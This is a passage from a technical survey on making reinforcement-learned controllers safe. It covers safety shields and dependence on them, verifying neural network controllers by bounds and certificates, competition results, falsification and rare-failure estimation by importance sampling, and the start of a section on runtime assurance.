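| Exact shield | The safe set, or a correct model | No failures | No failures while the shield is on |
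| Shield with sampled probabilities | Samples of every relevant action and state | Failure probability below a limit, with stated confidence | The same while the shield is on |
| Gaussian process shield | A backup controller and a region where it works | Failure probability below a limit once the surrogate is accurate | The same while the shield is on |
| Recovery policy learned without a model | A signal that marks failures | None at first | Depends on the accuracy of the learned risk |

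Benchmark results are broadly consistent with the table. *ProSh* (2025) compares a probabilistic shield with five constrained methods, including CPO and two Lagrangian ones, on six Safety Gymnasium tasks. In most cases, only one of the five was safe during training.

*Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares eight methods on four simulated tasks. The table shows the results for four of the methods on the two hardest tasks, averaged over five training runs.

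| Method | Quadrotor: reward | Quadrotor: violations | Four-legged robot: reward | Four-legged robot: violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety method | 0.6 | 2,437 | 602 | 1,896 |
| Lagrangian method | 0.0 | 262,756 | 18 | 17,825 |
| Sudden switch to a safe controller | 17.5 | 50 | 1,881 | 0.2 |
| Gradual blend with a safe controller | 740.8 | 0 | 2,015 | 0 |

The Lagrangian method did worse than no safety method at all, though this may be due more to its settings than to the method itself. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, tried to replicate published comparisons and found that many were unfair. Some gave the safe learner easier starting states, some made the ordinary learner continue after a crash, and some tuned only the new method. When they corrected for this, almost all the claimed improvements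 disappeared. Differences in reward between methods are therefore somewhat suspect, but a count of zero violations is harder to produce by tuning a competitor badly.

The gradual blend is Cao and colleagues' own method. It executes

(1 − w) · learned action + w · safe action,

where w is 0 deep inside the safe set and rises to 1 at its boundary. If the learned controller wants to accelerate at 2 m/s², the safe one wants to brake at 5 m/s² and w is 0.5, the car brakes at 1.5 m/s². With a sudden switch, very different proposals lead to the same executed action, so the learner can't tell which of them was better. When the safe controller pulled a cart towards one position and the task required another 10 or 20 cm away, learning with a sudden switch stalled after about 20,000 steps. The blend kept improving.

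The proof that a shield does not reduce performance assumes an exact shield and a learner that converges, so this result need not contradict it. Cao and colleagues' switch used a simple ellipsoid as its safe region, probably much smaller than the largest safe set, and their learner used neural networks without any guarantee of convergence. The blend's advantage on the four-legged robot is also uncertain, because the blend's reward varied by 758 points between runs.

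### Does the controller come to depend on the shield?

A controller trained with a shield may come to depend on it, because the shield prevents the failures the controller would learn from. Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 controllers on a pendulum and two spacecraft-docking tasks, tested them with and without the shield, and found that this dependence sometimes forms. In two-dimensional docking, one group of controllers succeeded in 92% of attempts with the shield and 34% without it. Penalising the learner for every intervention by the shield narrowed the gap to 73% with it and 46% without. In three-dimensional docking, controllers trained with this penalty did about as well with the shield (89%) as without it (92%). On the pendulum, the shield made no difference. Results also varied with the random numbers used in training, so controllers with the same design can differ in how much they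 depend on the shield.

Penalizing blocked actions doesn't always help. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a version of the game Snake in which the learner lost 100 points for every action the shield blocked. Controllers trained this way still did worse than one trained without a shield when all were tested without it, but they all performed about equally well with the shield on.

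Evidence also suggests that the benefits of training with a shield can last after it is removed. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) reports that a learner whose shield was switched off after 1,000 episodes kept performing better than one that had never had a shield. Phasing out the shield gradually worked even better and led to far fewer violations than unshielded training, though it didn't prevent all of them. Cao and colleagues saw dependence on the safe controller fall in a real cart-pole that learned at 50 decisions per second, as that controller's weight decreased during training.

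The type of shield may also matter. Hamilton and colleagues found that controllers became most independent of the shield when it switched suddenly at a precomputed boundary, because intervening late lets the learner explore more. Cao and colleagues found that sudden switching stalls learning. Both findings can be right, because Hamilton and colleagues judged the controllers without the shield, while Cao and colleagues judged how well the controller and shield worked together.

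A controller's dependence on its shield does no harm as long as the shield stays on and is correct, and in some designs it is useful. *Learning When to Act* (2026) describes controllers that also decide how long to wait before the next command. The controller for a pendulum waited an average of 0.385 seconds with the shield, and 0.266 seconds when the researchers disabled the shield and its penalty. The controller can wait longer with the shield on because the shield will catch a mistake.

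A shield calculated for a braking deceleration of 4.5 m/s² will let a car with worn brakes get too close to the wall. The car may still stop in time if the controller has learned to keep its own distance, but not if it always relies on the shield to brake. It therefore seems best to keep the shield on in operation, penalise its interventions during training and test the controller without it in a simulator.

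## Can a learned controller be proved to stay in the safe set?

Tests in a simulator cover only the runs that engineers try, while a proof can cover every state in a region. But a proof about the controller's commands may not show that the system stays safe. Suppose a program proves that a car's neural network commands full braking whenever the car is travelling at 20 m/s and is less than 38 m from a wall. The proof is correct, yet the car crashes from all of these states because it needs 40 m to stop.

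This proof shows only that certain inputs to the network never lead to a certain output. A **closed-loop** proof shows that the network and the plant together never reach the failure set from a given set of starting states. Engineers need closed-loop proofs, but these are much harder to obtain because each network output changes the plant's state, which is the network's next input.

### A two-neuron network by hand

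Suppose a drone should hover at a fixed height, and x is its distance above that height in metres. At each step, a network with two neurons chooses how far the drone moves up or down:

h₁ = max(0, x + 2)

h₂ = max(0, x − 2)

u = 1 − 0.5h₁ + 0.5h₂

For x between −2 and 2, this gives u = −0.5x, so the drone halves its error at every step. Further away, it moves 1 m towards the target at each step, which is the furthest it can move.

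**Interval propagation** calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. If the drone is 1 to 3 m too high, h₁ is between 3 and 5, and h₂ is between 0 and 1. The lowest possible u comes from the largest h₁ and the smallest h₂, which give 1 − 2.5 + 0 = −1.5. The highest is 1 − 1.5 + 0.5 = 0. This proves that the network never makes the drone climb when it is 1 to 3 m too high.

The true range of u is only −1 to −0.5. The calculated range is wider because it combines h₁ = 5, which requires x = 3, with h₂ = 0, which requires x to be 2 or less, so it is too loose to prove that the drone always descends by at least 0.4 m. Splitting the input at 2 m makes the bounds tight enough to prove this. They are −1 to −0.5 for x from 1 to 2 m, and −1.5 to −0.5 for x from 2 to 3 m.

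Most modern tools use a refined version of this method, called **branch and bound**. They split the range of inputs, or consider separately the cases where a neuron is on and where it is off, until they have proved every piece or found a counterexample. The maximum number of on-off patterns doubles with each neuron, so 300 neurons have up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰. The tools are practical only because good bounds let them settle most patterns in large groups.

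### Why the bounds grow in the closed loop

Now suppose the drone starts within 1 m of its target. Interval propagation correctly gives a u between −0.5 and 0.5. The next height is x + u, and adding the two ranges gives −1.5 to 1.5, although the drone is actually within 0.5 m of the target. The program then uses this overly wide range as the input for the next step.

| Step | True distance from target, at most | Distance by interval propagation, at most |
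|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 m | 1 m |
| 1 | 0.5 m | 1.5 m |
| 2 | 0.25 m | 2.25 m |
| 4 | 0.06 m | 5.06 m |
| 10 | 0.001 m | 57.7 m |

If being 5 m off target counts as failure, the program can't rule out failure after four steps, even though the drone is only 6 cm from its target by then. The bounds on the network's output were exact in the first step. The error comes from treating x and u as independent, which means the program allows for a drone that is 1 m too high and still climbs half a metre. Splitting the starting range into 20 pieces helps at first, but each piece still grows by half at every step and is almost 6 m wide after ten steps.

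A better method keeps the relation between x and u. If the program stores u as −0.5x instead of as a range, the next height is 0.5x and the bounds shrink as they should. A larger network is seldom a single straight line over the whole range, so tools enclose its output between two lines or in a shape such as a zonotope. These enclosures still include some values the network can't output, and the excess accumulates over the steps.

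Sometimes checking a few steps is enough to prove safety for unlimited time. From any height within 2 m of the target, the drone moves to a height within 1 m. Since the new range lies inside the old one, the drone can never leave the 2 m range.

### Certificates

A **certificate** proves safety without following the system step by step. It is a function that assigns a number to every state and satisfies a few conditions. Let x′ be the next state after x when the network is in control.

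A **Lyapunov function** V proves that the system settles at a target state. V must be zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and at every other state it must satisfy

V(x′) < V(x).

Abate (2025), in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, compares V to stored energy that decreases as the system approaches its target. For the drone, V = x² works. Within 2 m of the target, each step reduces V to a quarter of its previous value.

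A **barrier certificate** B proves that the system never reaches the failure set, whether or not it settles anywhere. It has three conditions:

- B(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state
- B(x) > 0 for every state in the failure set
- if B(x) ≤ 0, then B(x′) ≤ 0

A barrier certificate is a function B of the system's state that starts at or below zero and can never rise above it, so the system can't enter the failure set, where B is positive. Suppose gusts can move the drone by up to 0.6 m per step. B = |x| − 2 is then a barrier certificate, because the network brings the drone from anywhere within 2 m of x = 0 to within 1 m, and a gust can then push it out to 1.6 m at most. All states with B ≤ 0 belong to the safe set, because the network is a controller that keeps the system out of failure from there.

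Finding such a function by hand is difficult for most plants, so researchers train a second neural network to be the certificate. Abate describes a loop in which a learner adjusts the certificate until it satisfies the conditions at a sample of states. A solver with access to the full model then searches all states for a violation. If it finds one, the learner adds this counterexample to the sample and adjusts the certificate again.

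For the drone, the learner might first propose |x| − 1, which covers exactly the starting states. The solver returns x = 1 with an upward gust, because the drone would end up at 1.1 m. The learner might then propose |x| − 6, and the solver returns x = 5.5, which is already a failure. The third proposal, |x| − 2, has no counterexample.

A sound checker never accepts a certificate that violates one of the conditions at some state, so bad training can waste time but can't produce a false proof. However, failing to find a certificate doesn't show that the controller is unsafe, because a different function might have worked.

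### What current tools can prove

The first well-known targets for such proofs were the neural networks that approximate the tables of ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for drones. Each of the 45 networks has five inputs and 300 neurons. In 2017, Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues set out to prove ten properties, for example that a network doesn't advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. The checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

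These properties, applied to the networks, now form a set of 186 problems in an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools solved all 186, with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. They proved that the property holds in 139 problems and found counterexamples in the other 47.

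In the competition's main track, the best of 13 tools solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It also solved all 18 problems for an image classifier with 138 million parameters.

Some of the problems are certificate checks, in which one large network combines the controller, the certificate and the plant. The 12 safety certificates were for systems with two to six state variables. Three tools solved all of them, proving six and refuting six, so the check was necessary. Two tools also solved all 80 Lyapunov problems for a simple drone model, proving 68 and finding counterexamples to 12.

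Progress on step-by-step proofs of the closed loop has been slower. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which four tools attempted 12 benchmarks with two to 12 state variables. No controller had more than 1,000 neurons or more than five hidden layers, and the proofs had to cover between 0.4 and 40 seconds. Taking the best result for each of the 23 problems in the benchmarks, the tools proved 14, refuted seven and left two open, almost the same as in 2025.

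| Task | State variables | Hidden neurons | Time covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance from the car ahead | 6 | 100 | 5 s | Four tools proved it, in 0.1 to 3 s |
| Steer a simple vehicle to a target | 4 | 500 | 10 s | Three tools proved it, in 7 to 11 s |
| Steer a robot around an obstacle | 4 | 128 | 6 s | Two tools proved it, in 2 and 7 minutes |
| Bring a drone to a set height | 12 | 192 | 5 s | Two tools proved it, in 33 s and 58 minutes |
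| Dock a spacecraft without exceeding a speed limit | 4 | 512 | 40 s | Open |

The docking controller looked stable in simulation, but the calculated bounds grew until they were useless. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the speed limit, which depends nonlinearly on the distance to the other spacecraft. The other open problem is a pole balanced on a cart. Its controller acts 50 times per second for ten seconds, so a tool has to pass bounds through the network 500 times. One tool succeeded only after shrinking each of the four starting ranges to 40% of its original width, which leaves less than 3% of the original starting states.

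Training can make a proof easier. For the robot, Sasaki and colleagues also tested a controller trained on sets of states instead of single ones. One tool verified it in 2.3 seconds, compared with 412 seconds for the ordinary controller.

The longest proof for a full set of starting states covered 20 seconds. Such short times are a serious limitation, because the system may already be in an unrecoverable state when the proof ends. To show that a controller stays inside the safe set, a proof has to cover unlimited time or show that the system ends in states that engineers already know to be safe.

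The tools also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 tools in VNN-COMP gave at least one wrong answer or failed to back up a claimed counterexample. The winner made one such error. The tool with the most made 955, largely because of a late bug in how it wrote out its counterexamples. The runner-up made none, although its developers had an AI coding agent write it in two months. The true number of errors could be higher, because a false proof goes unnoticed unless someone finds a counterexample.

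Rounding can also change the answer in borderline cases, because many tools assume exact arithmetic while the computer that runs the network rounds every result. Ladner and colleagues want tools eventually to produce proofs that a separate program can check. Until then, it seems wise to confirm important results with a second tool and to require a margin larger than the rounding error.

### Repairing a controller that fails the check

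If a proof fails, engineers can retrain the controller, but this can cause new failures elsewhere. The state may already be unrecoverable before the last action, so the repair often has to change an earlier one.

*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) automates this search with a method called ReachECO. It works on controllers that divide the state space into many small cells and use a single action in each. The program calculates the reachable states step by step until some of them might lead to failure. It then looks for another action in the affected cells. If none helps, it goes back one step and searches for a safe sequence one step longer. Finally, it looks for a set of changes that solves all the problems together, since two repairs may need different actions in the same cell. It leaves all other cells unchanged.

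The first test was a simplified cruise control with two variables, the distance to a car moving at constant speed and the speed relative to that car. ReachECO repaired all five controllers and proved them safe for unlimited time. Knowing the unrecoverable states made verification and repair faster. For starting distances up to 30 m, the two together took an average of 163 seconds when the program didn't collect unrecoverable states, 29 seconds when it discovered and stored them along the way, and 3 seconds when it had the exact set from the start.

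For distances up to 100 m, ReachECO changed 8% of the cells when given the exact set and 13% when given only the failure set. Retraining the same type of controller on the states where the proof failed also made the proof succeed, but changed about 97% of the cells. Another retraining method, which was not given the set of unrecoverable states, produced no controller that passed every safety test.

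In a second task, a small car had no failures in 1,000 simulated runs, but the proof failed because the bounds reached the failure set after three steps. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, and the proof then succeeded. Kresse and colleagues can't tell whether the change removed a rare failure or was needed only because the bounds were overcautious. By the rule of three, 1,000 clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.3%, so the change seems worth making either way.

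ReachECO also certified three controllers for a version of the docking task, changing less than 0.001% of the cells in the one that was initially least safe. The competition uses a different type of controller, so its problem remains open. The method has so far worked only on systems with few variables, and searching many steps back takes a lot of computation.

### What is a proof worth if the model is wrong?

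All these proofs are about a model of the plant, so Bernstein's objection that no model is complete applies to them too. A proof might even do harm if engineers trust it and skip tests that would have revealed the model's error.

Two results from the closed-loop competition support this objection. In one benchmark, a network must bring a pendulum into a given range within half a second. Three tools proved that it does so if it updates its command every 0.05 seconds. The fourth tool can only model a network that responds continuously, and under that assumption the pendulum arrives too late. In another benchmark, networks advise a pilot on how to avoid a second aircraft. For one initial vertical speed, the same networks keep the aircraft far enough apart if the pilot always chooses the middle of the permitted accelerations, but not if the pilot chooses the worst one.

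A proof also requires a model of the sensors, because no tool can check a camera-based controller against every image the camera might record. For a taxiing aircraft, researchers placed a second network in front of the controller. This network generates an image from the aircraft's position and heading and two numbers that represent the surroundings. In VNN-COMP, nine tools solved all 60 problems based on this combination, in which they had to determine whether the controller stays close to a simpler approximation. But the proofs cover only images that the second network can generate, which may not include those taken through a dirty lens.

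The main argument for proofs is that simulated tests depend on the same model as a proof and also miss most of the states. A proof covers the states that tests miss, and engineers can reduce the dependence on an accurate model by using ranges instead of exact values. For example, the guarantee by Kresse and colleagues requires only bounds that contain the plant's true motion, not an exact model. Engineers can check these bounds by conformance testing.

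A proof can also show how much error is tolerable, which a simulated test without a failure does not. In the drone example, the certificate |x| − 2 allows for gusts of 0.6 m per step, but it would still hold if gusts and all model errors together moved the drone by up to 1 m per step. If the gusts stay within 0.6 m, the height sensor can be wrong by up to 0.8 m.

This protects well against errors whose size engineers can bound, but not against a mechanism missing from the model, such as the false frequency readings in the Blue Cut event. Likewise, in the drone example, if the height sensor freezes at zero, the network stops correcting, and steady gusts can carry the drone from 2 m to 5 m off target in five steps. Once engineers think of this fault and add it to the model, the checker will return it as a counterexample, which gives them good reason to install a second sensor.

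## How are rare failures found and counted?

The closed-loop proofs in the annual competition cover only small systems and short times. For a self-driving car in traffic or a national power grid, engineers have to rely on simulated runs, in which a well-trained controller seldom fails. They may want to find a single failure to fix its cause, or to learn how often failures happen to decide whether the controller is good enough. A search that steers towards failure finds one efficiently, but it produces failures far more often than they occur in operation, so estimating their frequency requires other methods.

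### Turning a requirement into a number

**Signal temporal logic** is a formal language for requirements on quantities that change over time. Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, use the example of a car whose speed must not exceed 120 in the first 20 seconds:

G[0,20] (speed ≤ 120),

where G stands for "globally", meaning at every moment of the interval. A few rules turn a formula and a simulated run into a number called the **robustness**, which is negative if the run violates the requirement.

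| Requirement | Robustness |
|---|---|
| speed ≤ 120 | 120 − speed |
| A and B | The smaller of the two values |
| A or B | The larger of the two values |
| Not A | The value of A with the opposite sign |
| A at every moment of an interval | The smallest value of A in the interval |
| A at some moment of an interval | The largest value of A in the interval |

For the speed limit, the robustness is 120 minus the highest speed in the first 20 seconds. If the simulated driver presses the accelerator fully for about 17 seconds and then eases off, the highest speed is 119.6 and the robustness is about 0.4. If the driver keeps the accelerator fully pressed, the car reaches 120.2 and the robustness is −0.2.

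**Falsification** is the search for an input that makes the robustness negative. The program simulates the system's response to an input, calculates the robustness and uses the results so far to choose the next input. A pass-or-fail result would be the same for top speeds of 60 and 119.6, but the robustness shows which run came closer to a violation.

Robustness can mislead the search if a requirement mixes units. Suppose that if a car's engine stays below 3,000 rpm for 30 seconds, the car must stay below a speed of 35 for four seconds. A run violates this only if the engine stays below 3,000 rpm and the car exceeds 35. If the engine peaks at 3,400 rpm and the car at 30, the two differences from the limits are 400 and 5, and the robustness is the larger one, 400. The search gets no information about the car's speed until the engine is within 5 rpm of its limit. The tool ForeSee avoids this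 by working on one part of the requirement at a time.

### Which searches succeed

The competition also has a falsification category, in which eight tools took part in 2026. Each tool had ten attempts per requirement, with up to 1,500 simulations per attempt (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026, *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report*). The table shows some results for the speed limit when the accelerator and brake could change abruptly only every five seconds.

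| Search method | Successful attempts | Average number of simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Random inputs | 0 of 10 | – |
| Surrogate of the car (ARIsTEO) | 0 of 10 | – |
| Robustness plus hand-written hints (ATheNA) | 0 of 10 | – |
| Bayesian optimisation (Ψ-TaLiRo) | 5 of 10 | 1,132 |
| Search by parts of the requirement (ForeSee) | 8 of 10 | 473 |
| Reinforcement learning (CRLFal) | 10 of 10 | 31 |
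| Language model (GLLMPro) | 10 of 10 | 1 |

The comparison slightly disadvantages Bayesian optimisation, which split its 1,500 simulations among all the requirements for the car. The language model, a GPT-5 version from August 2025, needed only one simulation because the inputs had their real names, and "throttle" and "brake" suggest how to make a car go too fast. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues also give their language model the output signals and the time when the robustness was lowest. It needed fewer simulations on average than the existing tools for 14 of 21 requirements, and for six it usually succeeded on the first try. This advantage is probably smaller for failures that don't follow from common sense, such as an odd interaction between two components.

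Khandait and colleagues named no winner because no tool was best in every case. No reported attempt found a violation of the requirement for a steam condenser with a neural network controller. The team also simulated the reported violations again. Some violations from one tool did not appear in the full simulation, because that tool checks the signals only at certain moments.

### Searching for the most likely failure

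Falsification may return a failure that nobody can prevent and that hardly ever happens, such as an oncoming car that swerves into the lane at the last moment. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, look for the most likely path to a failure instead. They use reinforcement learning, but the learner controls the disturbances and the system under test is its opponent. The learner's reward has three parts:

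- log p(x | s) at every step, where p is the probability of the disturbance x in state s
- a large bonus if the run ends in a failure
- −d if it doesn't, where d is how far the run was from a failure

The logarithm is there because the probability of a whole path is the product of the probabilities of its steps, and the logarithm of a product is a sum. If two gusts, each with a probability of 1 in 10, can together bring down a drone, that path has a probability of 1 in 100. The learner ranks it above a path with a single gust that has a probability of 1 in 1,000.

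Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of the collision-avoidance system ACAS X. The learner controlled how the pilots flew whenever no advisory was active. They counted a near mid-air collision when two aircraft came within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. The search found near mid-air collisions in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters and 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. In a comparison on two-aircraft encounters, random simulation found none in the same computing time.

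The 18% comes from encounters that started in positions likely to lead to a conflict, and the learner then steered the aircraft into danger, so the figure is not a failure rate. In about six million simulated encounters drawn from a model of real air traffic, a later version of ACAS X had 1.7 near collisions per 10,000, compared with 2.2 for its predecessor, TCAS.

The failures did show the developers what could go wrong. In one encounter, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds the pilot needed to respond, so the pilot started the advised climb from below the other aircraft. In another, three aircraft exchanged contradictory messages in pairs, and all three received the same instruction. The developers already knew of this problem and were working on it. Some failures occurred only when there was a sudden, violent manoeuvre just before the aircraft passed each other. Alerting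 pilots earlier could prevent some of these failures, but it would also produce more unnecessary alerts.

The method can also compare two systems. Lee and colleagues searched 2,700 encounters for cases in which ACAS X failed and TCAS did not, and found such cases in 10. They found the reverse in 22. This comparison is useful before a learned controller replaces an older one, because even a safer controller can fail in situations the older one handled.

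### Learned and conventional controllers on the same plants

In *When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI* (2021), Song, Lyu and colleagues took nine simulated plants with conventional controllers and trained replacement controllers by reinforcement learning. They then used four falsification methods to search for violations of the main safety requirement, giving each method 30 attempts of up to 300 simulations. The table shows how many of the best method's attempts succeeded for six of the plants.

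| Plant | Conventional controller | Learned controllers |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical reactor | 30 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Steam condenser | 30 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Engine fuel control | 11 | 0, 30, 30 |
| Lane keeping | 30 | 0, 30, 30, 30 |
| Adaptive cruise control | 16 | 1, 9, 25 |
| Automatic parking | 0 | 30, 30 |

Neither conventional nor learned controllers were safer in every case. The steam condenser's conventional controller overshot its target on the first simulated input, and the learned parking controllers also failed on their first input. Among learned lane-keeping controllers that differed only in how they had been trained, one withstood every attempt to make it fail, while three others failed in all 30 attempts. A result for learned controllers in general is therefore weak evidence about any particular one.

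Combining the two types didn't always help either. For fuel control, a controller that switched between them according to the situation didn't fail in any attempt. For the chemical reactor, a similar combination failed in 11 of 30 attempts, although the learned controllers alone had not failed.

Song and colleagues conclude that falsification tools are not effective enough for learned controllers. The methods' results differed enough to justify this concern. For one learned fuel controller, one method found a violation in all 30 attempts and two others in none. Finding no violations doesn't by itself prove that a tool is ineffective, since the controller may meet its requirement.

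### What it costs to count failures

If the failure rate is r, N independent runs contain about Nr failures, and this number typically varies by √(Nr). The relative error is therefore

1/√(Nr).

To estimate a failure rate r with a standard error of 10%, engineers need to observe about 100 failures, which takes about 100/r runs. About a third of such estimates will still be off by more than 10%. If the rate is one in a million, engineers need about 100 million runs. At 42 seconds per run, as in the study of the French grid, these would take one processor about 133 years.

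Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, counted collisions in simulations of a self-driving car crossing an intersection using faulty distance and speed readings. When a second vehicle came from the same road, they found 1,028 collisions in 707 million runs, or 1.45 per million. These runs and another 63.5 million for the other three directions took three weeks on a computer cluster.

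### Importance sampling

**Importance sampling** reduces the number of runs by making dangerous conditions more common in the test and correcting for this afterwards. Let p(x) be the probability of conditions x in real operation, and let F(x) be 1 if the system fails under them and 0 otherwise. The failure rate is

r = Σ p(x) · F(x).

Engineers can choose another distribution q for the test. Multiplying and dividing by q(x) changes nothing:

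r = Σ q(x) · [p(x)/q(x)] · F(x).

They can therefore draw the conditions from q and count each failure with the weight w = p(x)/q(x) instead of 1. The sum of these weights divided by the number of runs estimates r.

Suppose a car meets ice on one trip in 10,000 and crashes on a tenth of those trips, so the true crash rate is 1 in 100,000. The engineers simulate 1,000 trips and put ice on half of them. Each crash on ice then has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. If 50 of the 500 icy trips end in a crash, the estimate is 50 × 0.0002/1,000, or 1 in 100,000. Its typical error is about 14%. Plain simulation would need more than five million trips to be as precise.

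But suppose the car also crashes because a sensor freezes on one dry trip in 20,000. That raises the true rate to 6 in 100,000. The test has only 500 dry trips, so there is a 97.5% chance that no sensor freezes during it, in which case the engineers would still report 1 in 100,000 with an error of 14%. If a sensor does freeze, that one crash has a weight of 2 and raises the estimate to about 200 in 100,000. The method is correct on average, but nearly every result is far too low and a few are far too high.

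If frozen sensors have zero probability under q, even the average is wrong. Engineers can prevent this by running part of the test under normal operating conditions, like the dry trips here. However, by the rule of three, 500 clean trips show only that fewer than about 0.6% of trips fail from unknown causes. Importance sampling therefore greatly speeds up counting failures of a known kind, but does little to rule out unknown ones.

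### Accelerated driving tests

Feng, Sun and colleagues applied this idea to whole traffic scenes in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023). They trained the surrounding vehicles to create dangerous situations more often than real drivers do, without biasing the estimated accident rate. According to Mcity, the University of Michigan's test centre for autonomous vehicles, the researchers made the training practical by removing the long stretches in which everyone drives as expected and keeping the moments when a vehicle must react, such as when another driver runs a red light.

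They then drove a real automated vehicle on highway and urban test tracks and used augmented reality to add simulated traffic. These tests were 1,000 to 100,000 times as fast as ordinary ones, so 1,000 to 100,000 runs would replace 100 million.

### Generating failures directly

The best q would contain only failures, in the same proportions as in real operation. Every weight would then equal r, so a single run would give r exactly. Nobody can write this distribution down without already knowing r, but a program can learn to approximate it.

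Wang and colleagues generated sequences of sensor errors with a diffusion model, a neural network that turns random noise into realistic samples in many small steps. In each round, the model generates a batch of sequences and the simulator calculates how close the two vehicles come. The program then trains the model on sequences that bring the vehicles at least as close as the closest tenth of the latest batch did, and directs it to generate sequences with even closer approaches in the next round.

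| Direction of the second vehicle | Collisions per million ordinary runs | Collisions among generated runs | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| South (same road) | 1.45 | 21% | 0.80 |
| West | 21.7 | 0.9% | 0.43 |
| East | 92.5 | 1.6% | 0.78 |
| North (oncoming) | 757 | 0.5% | 0.90 |

Collisions were about 147,000 times as common as in ordinary runs for the south, but only six times as common for the north. An older method that fits a bell-shaped distribution to the failures found none in the south, where the failures are widely scattered.

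Coverage measures how much of the variety of true failures the model reproduces. To calculate it, the program draws a ball around each collision from the ordinary runs, just large enough to include a set number of its nearest neighbours. It then counts the share of balls that contain at least one generated collision. The coverage of 0.43 for the west means that more than half of the balls contained none. This measure needs a large collection of true failures, so engineers can use it to test a method on a sample problem but not on a controller whose failures they don't yet know.

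*Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) shows how easily a diffusion-based failure sampler can miss a kind of failure. In a first attempt, one model was trained for all four directions, but collisions from the north dominated the training data and the model missed the others. Training a separate model for each direction avoided this, but only because the engineers knew how to divide the problem.

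Generated failures also don't give a failure rate by themselves. To weight them, engineers need the probability q with which the model produces each one, which is hard to calculate for a diffusion model. *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026) connects finding failures with estimating their rate. Exponential tilting multiplies the probability of each run by e^(−λρ), where ρ is the run's robustness, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. With λ = 1 per metre, this raises the probability of a run that ends at the failure boundary 148-fold relative to one that stays 5 m away. The paper shows that, for systems without randomness of their own, this kind of search amounts to optimal importance sampling. Most of the sampling takes place inside the learned model, so the search needs fewer simulations, but it will still miss any failure the model has not learned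 to produce.

### What does a search that finds nothing show?

If a search finds no failures, there may be none, or the search may have missed them. The rule of three can't be used to tell which, because it assumes independent runs and the runs of a search are not independent.

Even random runs give information only about the distribution they are drawn from. In the competition, ten random searches ran 15,000 simulations without breaking the speed limit of 120. This shows that fewer than about 0.02% of random inputs break it. But flooring the accelerator for 20 seconds breaks it every time, and real drivers do that far more often than it happens in random inputs.

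Part-X, another method in the competition, estimates the share of all possible inputs that violate a requirement. For one requirement on the spacing of five cars, it found no violations and put the upper bound on that share at zero with 95% confidence, yet two other tools found violations of the same requirement in eight of ten attempts. For two further requirements, the bound was also zero, although Part-X had found violations in all ten attempts. Violating inputs exist in all three cases, though they may make up only a tiny share of the total, so such a bound does not prove safety.

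A better check is to plant a known fault in the simulator and count how often the search finds it. If the search finds it in only two of ten attempts, then finding nothing in one attempt on the real controller is weak evidence that the controller has no faults. The evidence is stronger if the search finds many different planted faults every time, though real faults can be harder to find.

Engineers can also measure how much of the system a test has covered. A common measure for neural networks is the share of neurons that were active at least once. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) argues that such measures provide limited evidence about the safety of the whole system. For example, a drive on an empty road could activate every neuron in a car's network without testing how the car responds to traffic.

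Engineers learn more by dividing the states into cells and counting those the test has visited. For distances up to 100 m and speeds up to 30 m/s, cells of 5 m by 1 m/s give 600 cells, and the ones along the boundary v²/(2a) matter most. With more variables there are soon too many cells to visit, so engineers have to concentrate on those near the boundary. They should also check that each requirement was tested, because a ship that never meets another one, for example, obeys every rule about giving way. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025), which trains a controller for ships, separately records the share of encounters in which a traffic rule applied.

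### From a failure to a critical state

A failed run ends in a crash, but the crash usually becomes unavoidable earlier. To find that point, engineers go back through the run step by step and let the backup controller take over from each state. For example, if a learned controller starts to brake 38 m from a wall at 20 m/s, the last state from which braking could still have prevented the crash is one step earlier, at 40 m. That state and similar ones belong on the list of critical states.

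The engineers' next step depends on why the run failed. If the backup controller could have prevented the crash, they can train the learned controller from the states just before it. If the calculated safe set included a state from which even the backup controller failed, the set, the model or the backup controller is wrong. If the disturbance was stronger than the calculation allowed for, they have to widen the assumed range or knowingly accept the risk. Zheng and colleagues also use failures from testing to set the thresholds at which a monitor intervenes during operation.

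After retraining the controller, engineers have to search for failures again. The new version may have learned to handle only the failures it was trained on, so it helps to keep some known failures out of training and use them as a test. Engineers can also search for cases where the new version fails and the old one doesn't, to see whether retraining has caused new failures.

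## How is the knowledge used while the controller runs?

Proofs cover only small systems and short times, and searches can miss failures, so engineers also limit what a learned controller can do while it runs. **Runtime assurance** monitors the controller and replaces or corrects any action that would take the system out of the safe set. This is easier than proving the controller safe in advance, because the computer only has to compare the current state and next action with a boundary that engineers have already calculated.

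### The Simplex architecture

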